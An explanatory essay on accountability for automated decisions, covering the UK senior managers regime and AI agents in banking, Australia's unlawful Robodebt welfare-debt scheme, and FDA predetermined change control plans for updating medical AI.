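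In June, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, told a conference in Portugal that relying on a human in the loop for everything an agent does is "unlikely to be realistic", and that existing frameworks were not designed for autonomous agents, according to Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules*. The Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, has since called for an AI "kill switch", according to Popowicz's *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* (2026). For anyone to have the authority to stop a system, the commercial bank using it would also have to decide in advance who may use the switch.

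The experiments on reviewers give the officials good reason to doubt individual checks. But a senior manager can't replace those checks, because she will never see the applicant's file. If banks stop reviewing individual refusals, they need another way to find the wrong ones, such as re-examining a random sample. Otherwise a pattern of bad refusals will probably go unnoticed, even though a senior manager is accountable for it.

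Shaping Tomorrow reports that the Federal Reserve and two other US agencies amended their guidance on model risk to exclude generative and agentic AI, but the PRA has kept AI within SS1/23 and discussed how to apply it with 21 firms in October 2025. The PRA's approach seems better for now. A bank that cannot validate an AI agent should have to explain why it is using the agent, and an exemption would remove the occasion for supervisors to ask.

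Managers still don't know exactly what "reasonable steps" means for AI. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee accused the regulators of a "wait-and-see" approach and asked the FCA for practical guidance by the end of the year, including on how much assurance it expects from senior managers. In her *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026), Breeden rejected that description of the Bank's approach. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published in October, collects examples of good and poor practice from its work with firms.

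### A lighter regime

Officials are putting more weight on senior accountability. At the same time, the Treasury and both regulators want to halve the regime's overall burden on firms while keeping individual accountability robust, according to *Key update on SM&CR reforms* (2026), a briefing by the law firm HFW. The first changes took effect in April 2026.

One of them concerns vacancies. Previously, a stand-in could fill a senior role without approval for up to 12 weeks, and the regulator had to decide on a permanent or interim appointment within that time. Now the firm has 12 weeks to apply, and the regulator then has up to three months to decide. Someone whom no regulator has approved could therefore run a bank's lending for almost six months. However, the PRA now applies the senior managers' conduct rules to stand-ins too, and it rejected requests to extend the 12 weeks to about 26.

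Firms may also send updated statements of responsibilities and maps to the regulator every six months, and need to submit only the latest version. If responsibility for the lending model passed from one manager to a second and then a third within that period, the regulator's copy might never show the second manager. The bank would have to establish from its own records who was in charge when the model failed.

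A second phase is likely to change more. The PRA plans to consider how to reduce the number of roles that need advance approval, and to review what statements of responsibilities must contain. Advance approval is an imprecise check on whether someone understands AI, so requiring it for fewer roles may do little harm. The statements are more valuable, because they are why Abarca could not plausibly argue that SABIS was someone else's responsibility.

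### Whether the regime changes conduct

The PRA describes the regime as "widely regarded" as having made firms safer, which is a claim about opinion. Its 2020 evaluation also relied heavily on opinion. About 95% of the firms it surveyed said the regime was having a positive effect on individual behaviour. Firms have an obvious reason to tell their supervisor that its rules work. But they also pay for the regime, and when the government invited criticism in 2023, they mostly asked the government to simplify it rather than abolish it.

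Neither source compares firms under the regime with similar firms outside it. Banks joined in 2016, amid many other reforms that followed the financial crisis, so an improvement since then could have several causes. The regime reached insurers in 2018 and most other financial firms in 2019, so researchers might get better evidence by comparing how often customers complained or systems failed in firms that joined early and late.

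Penalties against senior managers have been rare. Macfarlanes reports that the FCA had 47 open investigations into them in April 2022, but an investigation need not end in a penalty. In the best-known early case, the regulators fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 in 2018 for trying to identify a whistleblower. That was his own misconduct rather than a failure to control the area he ran. Abarca's case is a closer parallel to an AI model failure, and the fine came five years after the migration.

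A low number of fines could mean that managers have become careful or that regulators seldom manage to build a case. But TSB's experience shows that naming someone isn't enough to prevent a failure. The regime was in force for almost the whole of the migration programme, Abarca's responsibilities were in writing, and the PRA had warned the bank that it might be more vulnerable to disruption than better-established competitors. The regime clearly did make it possible to establish afterwards who should have asked more questions.

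### Accountability sinks

In *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), Dan Davies, a former bank analyst, argues that modern organisations are full of "accountability sinks", arrangements such as rule books or computer systems that separate the people affected by a decision from anyone who could change it. One of his examples is from Amsterdam's Schiphol airport in 1999, where airline staff put 440 squirrels in a shredder because they had arrived without the right papers. The staff were following a policy they had not made, and the people who had made it were not there to see the result.

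Davies is interested in blame, but more interested in information. When nobody who hears a complaint can act on it, the organisation stops learning that its rules produce absurd results. The refused loan applicant encountered this kind of accountability sink when she rang the bank.

The senior managers regime removes one of the benefits of a sink, since an executive can no longer avoid responsibility by saying that the system decided. It does much less to restore the flow of information. The head of lending owes her duty to the regulator rather than to the applicant, and her statement of responsibilities also goes to the regulator. An applicant can complain to the bank and then to the Financial Ombudsman Service, but the head of lending will learn about a faulty model from these complaints only if somebody counts them and reports them to her.

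The duty to take reasonable steps could even create new sinks, because a manager who expects to have to defend herself has good reason to collect signatures. At TSB, executives completed a grid of assurance questions and then attested in writing that their departments were ready. The attestations were identical except for Abarca's extra paragraph about SABIS. Each executive could cite the process as evidence that the bank was ready.

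The best reply to this worry is that the PRA did not accept the paperwork as an answer. It asked what Abarca had done to verify the letter, and fined him for doing too little. But a bank learns very slowly if it waits for its regulator to ask. An internal auditor might have prevented the failure by picking one attestation at random before the migration and tracing it back to the test results.

### How much one person can know

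Suppose the bank has 400 models. If the senior manager responsible for model risk spent one hour a year on each, that would take about a quarter of her working time, and an hour is hardly enough to understand a complex model. So she can't understand each system as well as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require of the person who answers for it.

The model owner is a better candidate than the senior manager to answer for a particular model. SS1/23 makes the owner accountable for that model, even when the bank appoints a senior manager over the whole framework. The board needs to understand the most important models well enough to challenge their results. The senior manager is responsible for making sure that validation is independent and has enough staff, and that someone acts on its findings.

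That job requires a different kind of knowledge, which one person can reasonably have. The senior manager can know which models are overdue for validation, which have exceeded their error limits and which are running under a temporary exemption. She can also find out how often the validators have blocked a model. If they never have, she should be about as worried as she would be by a loan officer who has never reversed a refusal.

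All of this depends on validators who can tell a good model from a bad one. If the firms at the Bank of England's roundtables are right that validation can't keep up with AI agents, the senior manager will receive assurances that nobody beneath her can check. She would be in much the same position as Abarca with his letter from SABIS. But unlike the loan officer, she can keep the agents out of lending or confine them to tasks the bank can test. If she does neither, it is fair to hold her responsible for what they do.

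## Robodebt: an automated welfare debt scheme in Australia

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government used an automated system, later nicknamed Robodebt, to recover welfare payments it believed it had overpaid. As at TSB, there were named people in charge, with a minister and a senior official answering for each of the two departments involved. But officials removed a check that protected recipients and changed the standard for measuring their income. They did this without the change in the law that the government's own advisers had said was needed.

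Robodebt is a useful example of an organisation that uses software to skip a check, makes people disprove the output, and carries on despite warnings, all of which can happen with AI too. It is a poor guide to systems that behave unpredictably or that nobody can explain, because it applied fixed rules rather than machine learning, and anyone with a calculator could reproduce its results. It also offers little evidence about automation bias, because usually nobody reviewed the result. Officials knew before the launch that the rule was flawed, yet the government took more than four years to stop using it. A flaw in a machine-learning model would probably be harder to find and prove.

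### Before and after 2015

Australian law sets welfare payments fortnight by fortnight, so recipients report what they earned in each fortnight. For more than 30 years, welfare agencies had compared these reports with income data from other agencies, such as the tax office. A mismatch didn't prove an overpayment, because the tax office's figure usually covered a much longer period.

According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026), experienced compliance officers at the Department of Human Services investigated mismatches before 2015 by contacting the recipient and her employers to find out what she had earned and when. They averaged her income over the year only if a full investigation had not produced enough information. Robodebt replaced the officers' investigation with a letter asking the recipient to explain the mismatch.

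| | Before 2015 | Under Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| Who checked income? | A compliance officer | Software, usually with no human involvement |
| What evidence did the department use? | Details from the recipient and her employers, with averaging as a last resort | Whatever the recipient supplied, and otherwise her average income |
| Who had to prove what? | The department had to investigate before it claimed a debt | The recipient had to show that she did not owe one |
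| How many cases? | About 30,000 of the riskiest a year | 866,857 planned |

The scheme covered payments as far back as the 2010–11 tax year, so some recipients had to find payslips about five years old. *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (Kyrou, 2024), a speech by the president of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, adds that the department assumed the recipient was at fault and charged a 10% "recovery fee". The department collected the money from later benefits and tax refunds, and sent debt collectors after people who did not respond.

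### The averaging error

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the tax year. She then loses her job and receives benefits for the other 13, truthfully reporting that she has no income. The tax office correctly records that she earned A$26,000 that year. The software divides this by 26 and assumes she earned A$1,000 every fortnight. She therefore appears to have hidden A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights when she was on benefits.

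If the full benefit is $600 a fortnight, and someone earning $1,000 is entitled to $200, the software calculates an overpayment of $400 a fortnight, or $5,200 in total. The recovery fee brings the bill to $5,720, although she owes nothing. The software also underestimates her income for the months she was working, but this doesn't help her because she wasn't claiming benefits then.

Averaging works for people who earn the same amount all year, but they are less likely to need benefits. Many recipients are students or casual workers whose income changes from one fortnight to the next. In late 2014, staff at Human Services tested averaging on past records. For 2010–11, it produced a debt in 94% of cases. According to a memo covering three years of records, averaging made debts about 13% larger.

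### How the change got past Cabinet

Human Services designed the scheme, but the Department of Social Services was responsible for welfare policy. In November 2014 a policy adviser at Social Services warned that averaging did not comply with the legislation, and that the government could not defend the resulting debts in a tribunal or court. In December one of the department's lawyers advised, in a single sentence, that such debts might not be consistent with the law. Officials at Social Services planned to drop the idea, but nobody told Human Services before Christmas.

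In February 2015 Human Services acknowledged in a minute to ministers that the scheme would need a change in the law. Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services, approved further work on the scheme. On 25 March the Cabinet committee that approves spending received a proposal that did not mention averaging. It stated that the scheme needed no legislation and would not change how the government assessed income. The committee approved the proposal.

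The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Mark Withnell, a senior manager at Human Services, had told Social Services officials that the revised scheme would not use averaging. He had also deleted the reference to averaging from the proposal and added a statement that nothing would change. Two of those officials realised before the committee met that the scheme did use averaging, but by then they had accepted Human Services' argument that averaging was the same last resort compliance officers had always used.

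The argument was wrong because the meaning of "last resort" had changed. It used to mean that an officer had looked for evidence and not found enough, but now it meant that the recipient had not supplied any. Officials had also changed the decision standard by removing the investigation. That standard depended on an Act that only Parliament could amend, unlike standards that can legitimately change in other ways, such as when a regulator approves an update to a medical device.

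Social Services could have stopped the scheme by refusing to agree to the proposal. Whether Morrison should have stopped it is more controversial. The Royal Commission, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, found that he knew the scheme involved averaging and had recently read that it needed legislation. It concluded that he should have asked why the advice had changed, and that by not asking, he allowed Cabinet to be misled.

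The National Anti-Corruption Commission disagreed, finding that ministers reasonably treated a final proposal as the departments' guarantee that they had resolved any legal problems. The Robodebt proposal was one of 51 social services proposals in that year's budget. If Morrison had asked, officials would probably have told him that they now understood the scheme better and considered it lawful.

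That may be true, but to answer the question, Social Services would at least have had to explain why it changed its mind. The National Anti-Corruption Commission was also looking for dishonesty, a much narrower issue than whether a minister was careful enough. The PRA did not accuse Carlos Abarca of dishonesty when it fined him for passing on an assurance he had not checked. Morrison would have found it harder to defend himself under a duty to take reasonable steps.

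### Warnings after the launch

By the end of 2016, critics were publicly questioning whether the debts were accurate and lawful. Human Services paused the scheme in January 2017 to fix operational problems, so the department had the authority to stop it. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, opened an inquiry and asked Social Services for its legal advice.

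The Royal Commission found that Social Services sent the Ombudsman the 2014 advice with more favourable advice from 2017, and falsely said that the scheme had changed in between. The Ombudsman concluded in April 2017 that the scheme was consistent with the law, and Human Services resumed it. The Ombudsman could have compared the averaging method with the Act without the department's help, so the deception does not fully explain this conclusion.

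Recipients could also appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. Kyrou reports that between 2016 and 2022 the tribunal questioned the legal basis for averaging in 431 decisions and accepted averaging in about 114. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled that averaging could not prove a debt. The department had not attended the hearing, though he had invited it, and had left two of his legal questions unanswered.

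Each ruling cancelled or sent back one person's debt, and the department kept using averaging for everyone else. The tribunal did not publish its decisions at this level, so other recipients could not cite them. The department could have appealed to the tribunal's higher level, where rulings were usually public. But the department's lawyers found no legal error to appeal against, and in May 2018 one recommendation included a warning that an appeal would put averaging "squarely into the public arena".

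The Royal Commission found that nobody had told the head of the department about these rulings. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that even the official who ran the department's internal reviews had not read Carney's ruling. A human could therefore review a recipient's debt, much as European law requires for some automated decisions, without knowing that averaging was unlawful.

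Other people could also have intervened. In July 2017 a tax office director told Human Services to stop using the tax office's data unless it urgently gave an assurance about how it was using the data, according to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*. The tax office could have stopped the scheme by withholding the data, but the scheme continued for two more years. Also in July 2017, a barrister, Peter Hanks, argued at a conference that averaging was unlawful, and a Human Services lawyer sent a summary to the department's head, Kathryn Campbell.

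In May 2017 the consulting firm PwC gave Alan Tudge, then the minister for human services, a presentation on the scheme's operational failures. PwC had also nearly finished a written report, but someone at Human Services told the firm not to deliver it. The National Anti-Corruption Commission thinks this was probably Malisa Golightly, a deputy secretary who has since died, and that the department feared a leak. Social Services paid the law firm Clayton Utz for advice but left it as a draft. Lawyers Weekly reports that the department's head said she did not learn of it until November 2019. Because officials had chosen not to receive final versions of the report or the advice, they could truthfully say that none existed.

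### Amato and the settlements

Recipients had more success in the courts, where a ruling on averaging would be public and much harder to ignore. When Madeleine Masterton sued in early 2019, the government dropped her debt, which left the court with little to decide. Deanna Amato, whose tax refund the government had taken, then brought a similar case. In September the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, concluded that aspects of averaging were unlawful. In November the government stopped claiming debts based only on averages.

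On 27 November 2019, with the government's consent, the Federal Court declared that Amato's debt was invalid. The decision-maker had no evidence that could show she owed the money, since an average does not establish what someone earned in a particular fortnight. The recovery fee was also unlawful. The orders covered only Amato, but the same reasoning applied to every debt based on averages alone.

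The government unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about $751 million from 381,000 of them, according to a later Federal Court judgment in a class action, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026). In 2020 the government agreed to refund the money it had collected and pay $112 million in interest, according to a timeline by The Conversation. The court approved that settlement in 2021.

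The Royal Commission later published thousands of documents that the claimants had not seen when they settled. Some claimants used them to allege misfeasance in public office, meaning that officials knew their actions were unlawful and likely to cause harm, or recklessly ignored that risk. In 2025 the government agreed to a second settlement of up to $548.5 million, including $475 million in compensation, and Justice Beach approved it on 23 June 2026.

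Most claimants can choose between a fixed payment of $1,000 or $1,750 and an individual assessment, which can award up to $50,000 for psychiatric illness. People who became mentally ill after losing someone close to them can also claim if a Robodebt contributed to the death. About 125,000 people have registered, according to The New Daily (2026), so the average payment will be at most about $3,500 after the litigation funder receives its $35 million. The administrators expect to finish paying individual claims by July 2028, thirteen years after the scheme began.

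Beach thought the government could easily have been held liable for its officials' actions, because they were doing their jobs. The government's fallback duty to compensate victims was therefore fairly clear in law, but victims still needed two settlements and a public inquiry to benefit from it. The New Daily puts the total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion, whereas the package of measures that included Robodebt was supposed to save $1.7 billion over five years.

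### What happened to the officials

In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese quoted the inquiry's conclusion that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". In a sealed chapter, the Royal Commission referred Morrison and five senior public servants to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. The agency decided in April 2024 not to investigate, but its inspector found that its head had mishandled a conflict of interest. The agency then appointed a former High Court judge to reconsider the decision, and opened an investigation in 2025.

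In its March 2026 report, the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It found that Withnell had intentionally misled Social Services in 2015 and that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary there, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared the other four, Campbell, Morrison, Catherine Halbert and Annette Musolino, of corrupt conduct. In *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, Morrison (2026) welcomed the result as a rejection of the Royal Commission's findings about him.

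The agency did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because a criminal court could not use key parts of what they had told the agency. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* explains that an anti-corruption commission can compel people to answer its questions, but their answers cannot be used to convict them. This makes it easier to establish what happened but harder to punish anyone for it. Both officials had already retired.

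A separate inquiry by the Australian Public Service Commission, which oversees the conduct of public servants, found that 12 current and former officials had breached their code of conduct 97 times, according to SBS's *Human services officials breached code of conduct over robodebt, taskforce finds*. Campbell was responsible for 12 of the breaches, including failing to ensure that the department sought legal advice. Canberra Daily reports that all the investigations the Royal Commission recommended are now complete.

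### What the government has changed

The government accepted all 56 numbered recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), at least in principle. Several concern the steps that officials had evaded. The Royal Commission recommended that budget proposals state whether they need new legislation and include any legal advice on that question, and that heads of departments have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman. The National Anti-Corruption Commission says the government has implemented the recommendations on budgets and on dealing with the Ombudsman. These rules would have made it much harder for Withnell to remove the legal problem by editing a document.

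The Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the Administrative Appeals Tribunal in October 2024. It must publish decisions involving significant conclusions of law, and it can compel a department to attend a hearing. Its president must report systemic problems to ministers, and a senior panel can issue guidance that most other members have to consider. Kyrou would like to think that these changes would have led the tribunal to address Robodebt by March 2017, but he acknowledges that a department could still avoid a ruling by settling, as the department did with Masterton.

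Reform of automated decisions themselves has been slower. The Royal Commission asked the government only to "consider" a general legal framework and a body to audit automated systems. It recommended that agencies that automate decisions explain this in plain language, publish the business rules and algorithms for experts to examine, and give people a clear way to seek review. The government consulted on a framework in late 2024, but in March 2026 the independent MP Kate Chaney (2026) was still calling for stronger regulation.

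Since September 2024, an Australian government policy on AI has required most federal agencies to designate officials who are accountable for implementing it. A second version, in force since December 2025, also requires an accountable owner for each use of AI that it covers. But the policy defines AI as a system that infers how to produce its outputs, so it would probably not cover a fixed rule like Robodebt's. An amendment to the Privacy Act, due to take effect on 10 December 2026, covers computer programs in general. It requires organisations to disclose in their privacy policies the kinds of significant decisions they automate.

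A named owner might not have prevented Robodebt, since Withnell had a clear role in developing the scheme and used that role to mislead his colleagues. Publishing the business rules would probably have done more, because any welfare lawyer could then have compared the averaging formula with the Act in 2015, without a leak or a tribunal hearing. Publication helps less with a machine-learning model, because outsiders usually cannot tell from its code what standard it applies.

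### Law and politics, or automation?

Many people see Robodebt mainly as a failure of government. Monash Lens emphasises failings in public administration, and Beach calls the scheme a "fiasco in public administration". Morrison had publicly promised to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat", and the Royal Commission found that senior officials felt under pressure to find savings. Clerks could have averaged incomes by hand, just as unlawfully. On this view, better software would not have helped, because the software did what officials wanted.

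This account is mostly right about why the scheme began and survived, but less convincing about the harm. Compliance officers had used averaging for decades with few complaints because they investigated first and handled relatively few cases. Automation removed that investigation and increased the number of cases. It also gave employees fewer chances to look at a debt and object to it. Jeannie-Marie Blake, a compliance officer who worked on the scheme, says she told her superiors that averaging was wrong. Neilson (2026), in *Whistleblower alleges Services Australia threatened her over robodebt involvement*, reports that Blake is now suing the government over how it treated her. Her objections did not stop the scheme, so more human involvement would have helped only if managers had listened.

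The government could have automated the lawful parts of the process, using software to find mismatches, ask employers for payslips and send the results to an officer. But Human Services wanted to process 866,857 cases, and at 30,000 a year its officers would have needed almost 29 years to investigate them. Most of the promised savings depended on skipping those investigations.

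## Rules for changing medical AI after approval

Patients would lose out if every improvement to medical AI had to wait for a new approval. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) therefore lets a manufacturer get planned changes approved in advance, along with the tests each change must pass. The manufacturer can then make those changes without asking again, but it can't alter the list of approved changes or the tests on its own, whereas Robodebt's officials changed a standard that only Parliament could amend.

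### Approving something that changes

The FDA normally authorises a particular version of a device. If the manufacturer later makes a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, it generally has to apply again. This suits AI software much less well than a hip implant, which may keep the same design for years. *2025 Year in Review*, by the consultancy Innolitics, puts the median time to clear an AI device in 2025 at 142 days. A manufacturer that retrained its software every three months would have a new version ready before the FDA had cleared the last one.

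Software that is left unchanged may also become less accurate if a hospital buys new scanners or starts to treat older patients, because it was trained on earlier data. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) reports that manufacturers generally lock AI devices once they are on sale, and that current rules provide no systematic response when performance drifts. But if the software kept learning without limits, the FDA's evidence would soon apply to a version no longer in use.

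### The three parts of a plan

Section 515C of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (21 U.S.C. § 360e–4), which Congress added in December 2022, lets a manufacturer change a device without a new submission if the change is consistent with a "predetermined change control plan" the FDA has approved. The device must already be safe and effective without the change, so a manufacturer can't win approval for an inadequate device by promising to improve it.

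Manufacturers bring most AI devices to the American market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to an existing device. Under section 515C, the comparison must be with the version of the existing device that the FDA reviewed, before any changes made under its predetermined change control plan. Otherwise, a new device could be judged against a version that the FDA had never examined.

In its guidance *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024, reissued August 2025), the FDA expects a plan to have three parts.

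The description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. It should state how often they will happen, whether a person or the software will make them, and whether every hospital will get the same version.

The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the software, test it and release the update. The manufacturer sets the pass mark in advance and keeps the test data separate from the training data. It should compare each new version with the original as well as with the previous one, to catch gradual drift. If each update could lose two percentage points of sensitivity, the share of diseased patients that the software detects, five updates could each pass against the previous version while sensitivity fell from 90% to 80%. If a version fails and the manufacturer can't fix the problem, it must record the failure and drop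 the change.

The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their combined effect.

### What a manufacturer may change

Manufacturers may use a plan to improve the software's performance by retraining it, to make it work with new equipment, or sometimes to adapt it to a particular group of patients. The plan may not cover changes to the device's intended use. The FDA illustrates the limits with hypothetical devices.

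| Device | Allowed under the plan | Needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care monitor | Retraining to reduce false alarms while sensitivity stays within an agreed margin | Claiming to predict that a patient will become unstable, rather than detect it |
| Skin-lesion software for primary care | Adding two smartphones whose cameras meet the plan's specifications | Adding a thermal camera, or letting patients use the software themselves |
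| Ventilator-settings software | Retraining for patients with a particular condition at certain sites | The same retraining, tested against a different reference standard |
| Feeding-tube X-ray software | Detecting more misplaced tubes and supporting more X-ray machines | Flagging collapsed lungs on the same X-rays |

The monitor that learned to predict instability was arguably a better product, but the plan contained no method for testing predictions. The ventilator change was on the list, but the manufacturer still needed a new submission because it had changed how it decided what counted as a correct answer.

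If a manufacturer departs from its plan, the device generally becomes "adulterated and misbranded" and illegal to sell across state lines. The FDA can go to court to seize the product or stop its sale. Changing the plan generally requires a new submission, so a manufacturer can't lower the pass mark after a disappointing test, whereas AI developers can revise their own safety policies.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* describes how Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a disease that scars the lungs, was updated under a plan. The new version had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original. The manufacturer also had to show that the new version was no worse for subgroups of patients, and no patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets.

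### Five more cases, 990 more false alarms

Suppose a hospital runs AI software on 10,000 scans, 100 of which show a disease. The software scores each scan and flags those above a threshold. At the current threshold, it flags 90% of the scans that show the disease (its sensitivity) and leaves 90% of the healthy scans unflagged (its specificity). A lower threshold would raise sensitivity to 95% but reduce specificity to 80%.

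| | Current threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Cases found | 90 | 95 |
| Cases missed | 10 | 5 |
| False alarms | 990 | 1,980 |
| Share of flagged scans that show disease | 8.3% | 4.6% |
| Share of all scans classified correctly | 90% | 80.2% |

Only the cut-off has moved, so the software is no better or worse at telling diseased scans from healthy ones. The hospital finds five more cases and raises 990 more false alarms, or 198 for each extra case. This is probably a good trade if the disease kills quickly and a false alarm means a radiologist takes a second look, but probably a bad one if the disease grows slowly and every alarm leads to a biopsy. Test data can establish the numbers in the table, but not how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one missed case.

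Overall accuracy is higher at the current threshold, but like the error counts for the loan officers, it gives every mistake the same weight. Software that never flagged anything would have even higher accuracy, at 99%, but would miss every patient who was ill.

The people affected also have different interests. Five patients may get treatment sooner, but 990 healthy people face worry and further tests, which the hospital has to pay for. A manufacturer may prefer the lower threshold because a missed cancer is more likely than a false alarm to lead to a lawsuit. An engineer can calculate both columns, but a responsible decision-maker should choose between them.

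Under an FDA plan, the manufacturer proposes the trade-off between missed cases and false alarms, and the FDA authorises it. For example, if the agreed margin for the intensive-care monitor is two percentage points, an update could miss two more of every 100 cases in return for fewer false alarms. The plan needs limits on both kinds of error, because a limit only on missed cases would allow an update to raise any number of false alarms.

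An experiment by Afdideh and colleagues shows how easily such a choice can pass as routine. They tested software that automatically decides whether a retrained model is fit for release, using a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The first version of the model had a sensitivity of 72.3% and a specificity of 93.3%. A later version had 82.4% and 85.6%, and the software approved it without asking for clinical review. Among 10,000 patients, 100 of them with sepsis, the later version would find about ten more cases and raise about 760 more false alarms. The software referred another version to clinicians because sensitivity had fallen by 2.1 points, but it required a specificity of only 60%. They chose these limits as illustrations, and a hospital might be happy with the trade. In real use, though, whoever set the limits would have made the decision before anyone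 saw the results.

### "Substantial modification" in Europe

The EU's AI Act also lets companies plan changes in advance. Under Article 43(4), a high-risk system that undergoes a "substantial modification" needs a new conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system continues to learn after sale, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented for the first assessment are not substantial modifications.

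*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how detailed that documentation must be. A provider might write that it will "adjust operating points to maintain clinical performance" and later argue that this covered the drop in specificity from 90% to 80%. An FDA reviewer would ask for a number. A European assessor could do the same, but would have weaker grounds for insisting if the provider objected.

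Medical AI must also comply with the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has no direct equivalent of "substantial modification", so a provider may have to assess the same update under two different tests. Afdideh and colleagues find that no EU rule yet provides for an equivalent of the FDA's plans. European officials have some time to write such a rule, because the AI Act's high-risk rules don't apply to AI in regulated products until August 2028.

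### Hospitals that move the threshold themselves

An FDA plan covers only changes that the manufacturer makes. These can include changes for a single site, as with the ventilator software, but the manufacturer must describe in advance which local conditions justify them. The plan does not cover changes a hospital makes itself, such as changing a threshold.

A hospital may have a good reason to lower the threshold. If 1,000 of the 10,000 scans showed disease, the lower threshold would find 50 more cases and raise 900 more false alarms, or 18 false alarms per extra case instead of 198. A specialist cancer centre and a screening clinic could reasonably choose different thresholds for the same software.

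A hospital that sets a manufacturer's adjustable threshold within the FDA-authorised range is using the device as intended, and the choice of values is then the hospital's. If it sets the threshold outside that range, it can't rely on the manufacturer's tests. In the EU, this might also count as a substantial modification, in which case the hospital would take on the provider's duties under Article 25.

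These rules don't determine who inside the hospital may change the threshold. A manager with a backlog of flagged scans could raise it to shorten the queue, much as the bank's analyst raised the cut-off score to reduce defaults. The hospital needs its own process for controlling changes, such as a clinical committee that approves and records each one, and a named doctor who answers for it.

### Few devices have plans

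*Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) looked for these plans among 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. It found 43, or 5.4%, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). Other counts are higher, totalling 58 plans for 2024 and 2025 alone. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found plans for 28 of 168 devices authorised in 2024, and Innolitics counted 30 among 295 clearances in 2025.

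Poor records may explain some of the difference. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, a review of records up to April 2026, identified 34 radiology AI devices with plans. For nine of them, the FDA's public database did not match the device's own summary. By any of these counts, at least five in six newly authorised AI devices had no plan.

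Most changes in the radiology plans involved retraining on new data, supporting more equipment or improving the algorithm. The public summaries were often incomplete. They scored an average of 5 out of 8 against the FDA's guidance, and at least one scored zero. Dabek and colleagues found that 72% of plans publicly reported all four elements they looked for: a list of changes, a protocol, an impact assessment and a way of notifying users. About one in ten did not report a list of changes, so a hospital relying on the public summary could not tell whether an update was one of the planned changes.

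Dabek and colleagues see the low numbers as a missed opportunity and say the barriers are still unidentified. Some manufacturers may not intend to make changes large enough to need a plan. *From model failure to system harm* cites an analysis in which 44.9% of radiology AI devices had received software updates. That is far more than the share with plans, but many of those updates may have been too minor to need FDA approval.

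### What happens after release

A plan provides a way to approve changes, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice when the software needs changing. The radiology review found no public summary that described continuous monitoring or specified how far performance must fall before the manufacturer retrains the software. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* cites a study in which about 9% of FDA-approved healthcare AI models had plans for surveillance after release. Manufacturers may monitor more than they publish, but hospitals and patients can't check whether they do.

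The FDA also collects reports of adverse events. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examined how well this reporting works for AI, covering 943 events involving 823 devices between 2010 and 2023. According to Afdideh and colleagues' summary, the system was insufficient for assessing safety and effectiveness, partly because a gradual decline in performance is not a reportable event.

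Suppose sensitivity in the earlier example fell from 90% to 85%. The hospital would miss 15 of its 100 cases instead of 10, and each one would look like an ordinary error. The number of missed cases would typically vary by about three in either direction by chance alone, so one hospital could easily overlook the decline, even if it learned of every missed case. The manufacturer could detect the decline much sooner by combining results from many hospitals.

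Monitoring the incoming data is quicker because it doesn't require waiting for diagnoses. When Afdideh and colleagues compared patients from two hospitals, their software detected the difference every time in batches of at least 500 patients and raised no false alarms. But this method detects only changes in the patients, so it would miss a change in what the same symptoms indicate, which could make the model wrong without any visible change in its inputs.

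*From model failure to system harm* cites 266 reports about machine-learning devices, and 16% of those reports described actual harm. It also cites a study that found manufacturers had recalled 43 of 903 authorised AI devices. Neither figure can be turned into a rate of harm without knowing how often doctors used the devices and how many problems went unreported. In September 2025 the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure AI devices' performance in real use, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA seeks input on real world performance of AI enabled medical devices*.

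In the guidance, the FDA suggests that manufacturers consider how they will respond to unexpected problems, whether they will be able to restore an earlier version, and whether users can decline an update. It doesn't specify how far performance must fall before a manufacturer has to restore an earlier version.

### Too narrow or too trusting?

Plans for future changes work best for software with one task and a clear right answer. FDA Law Blog's *Small Change* (2025) notes that the FDA wants only a "limited number" of modifications, each described specifically. A device built on a general-purpose language model may answer thousands of kinds of question, and a new version of the model could change any of the answers. A manufacturer that rents the model from another company may not control it.

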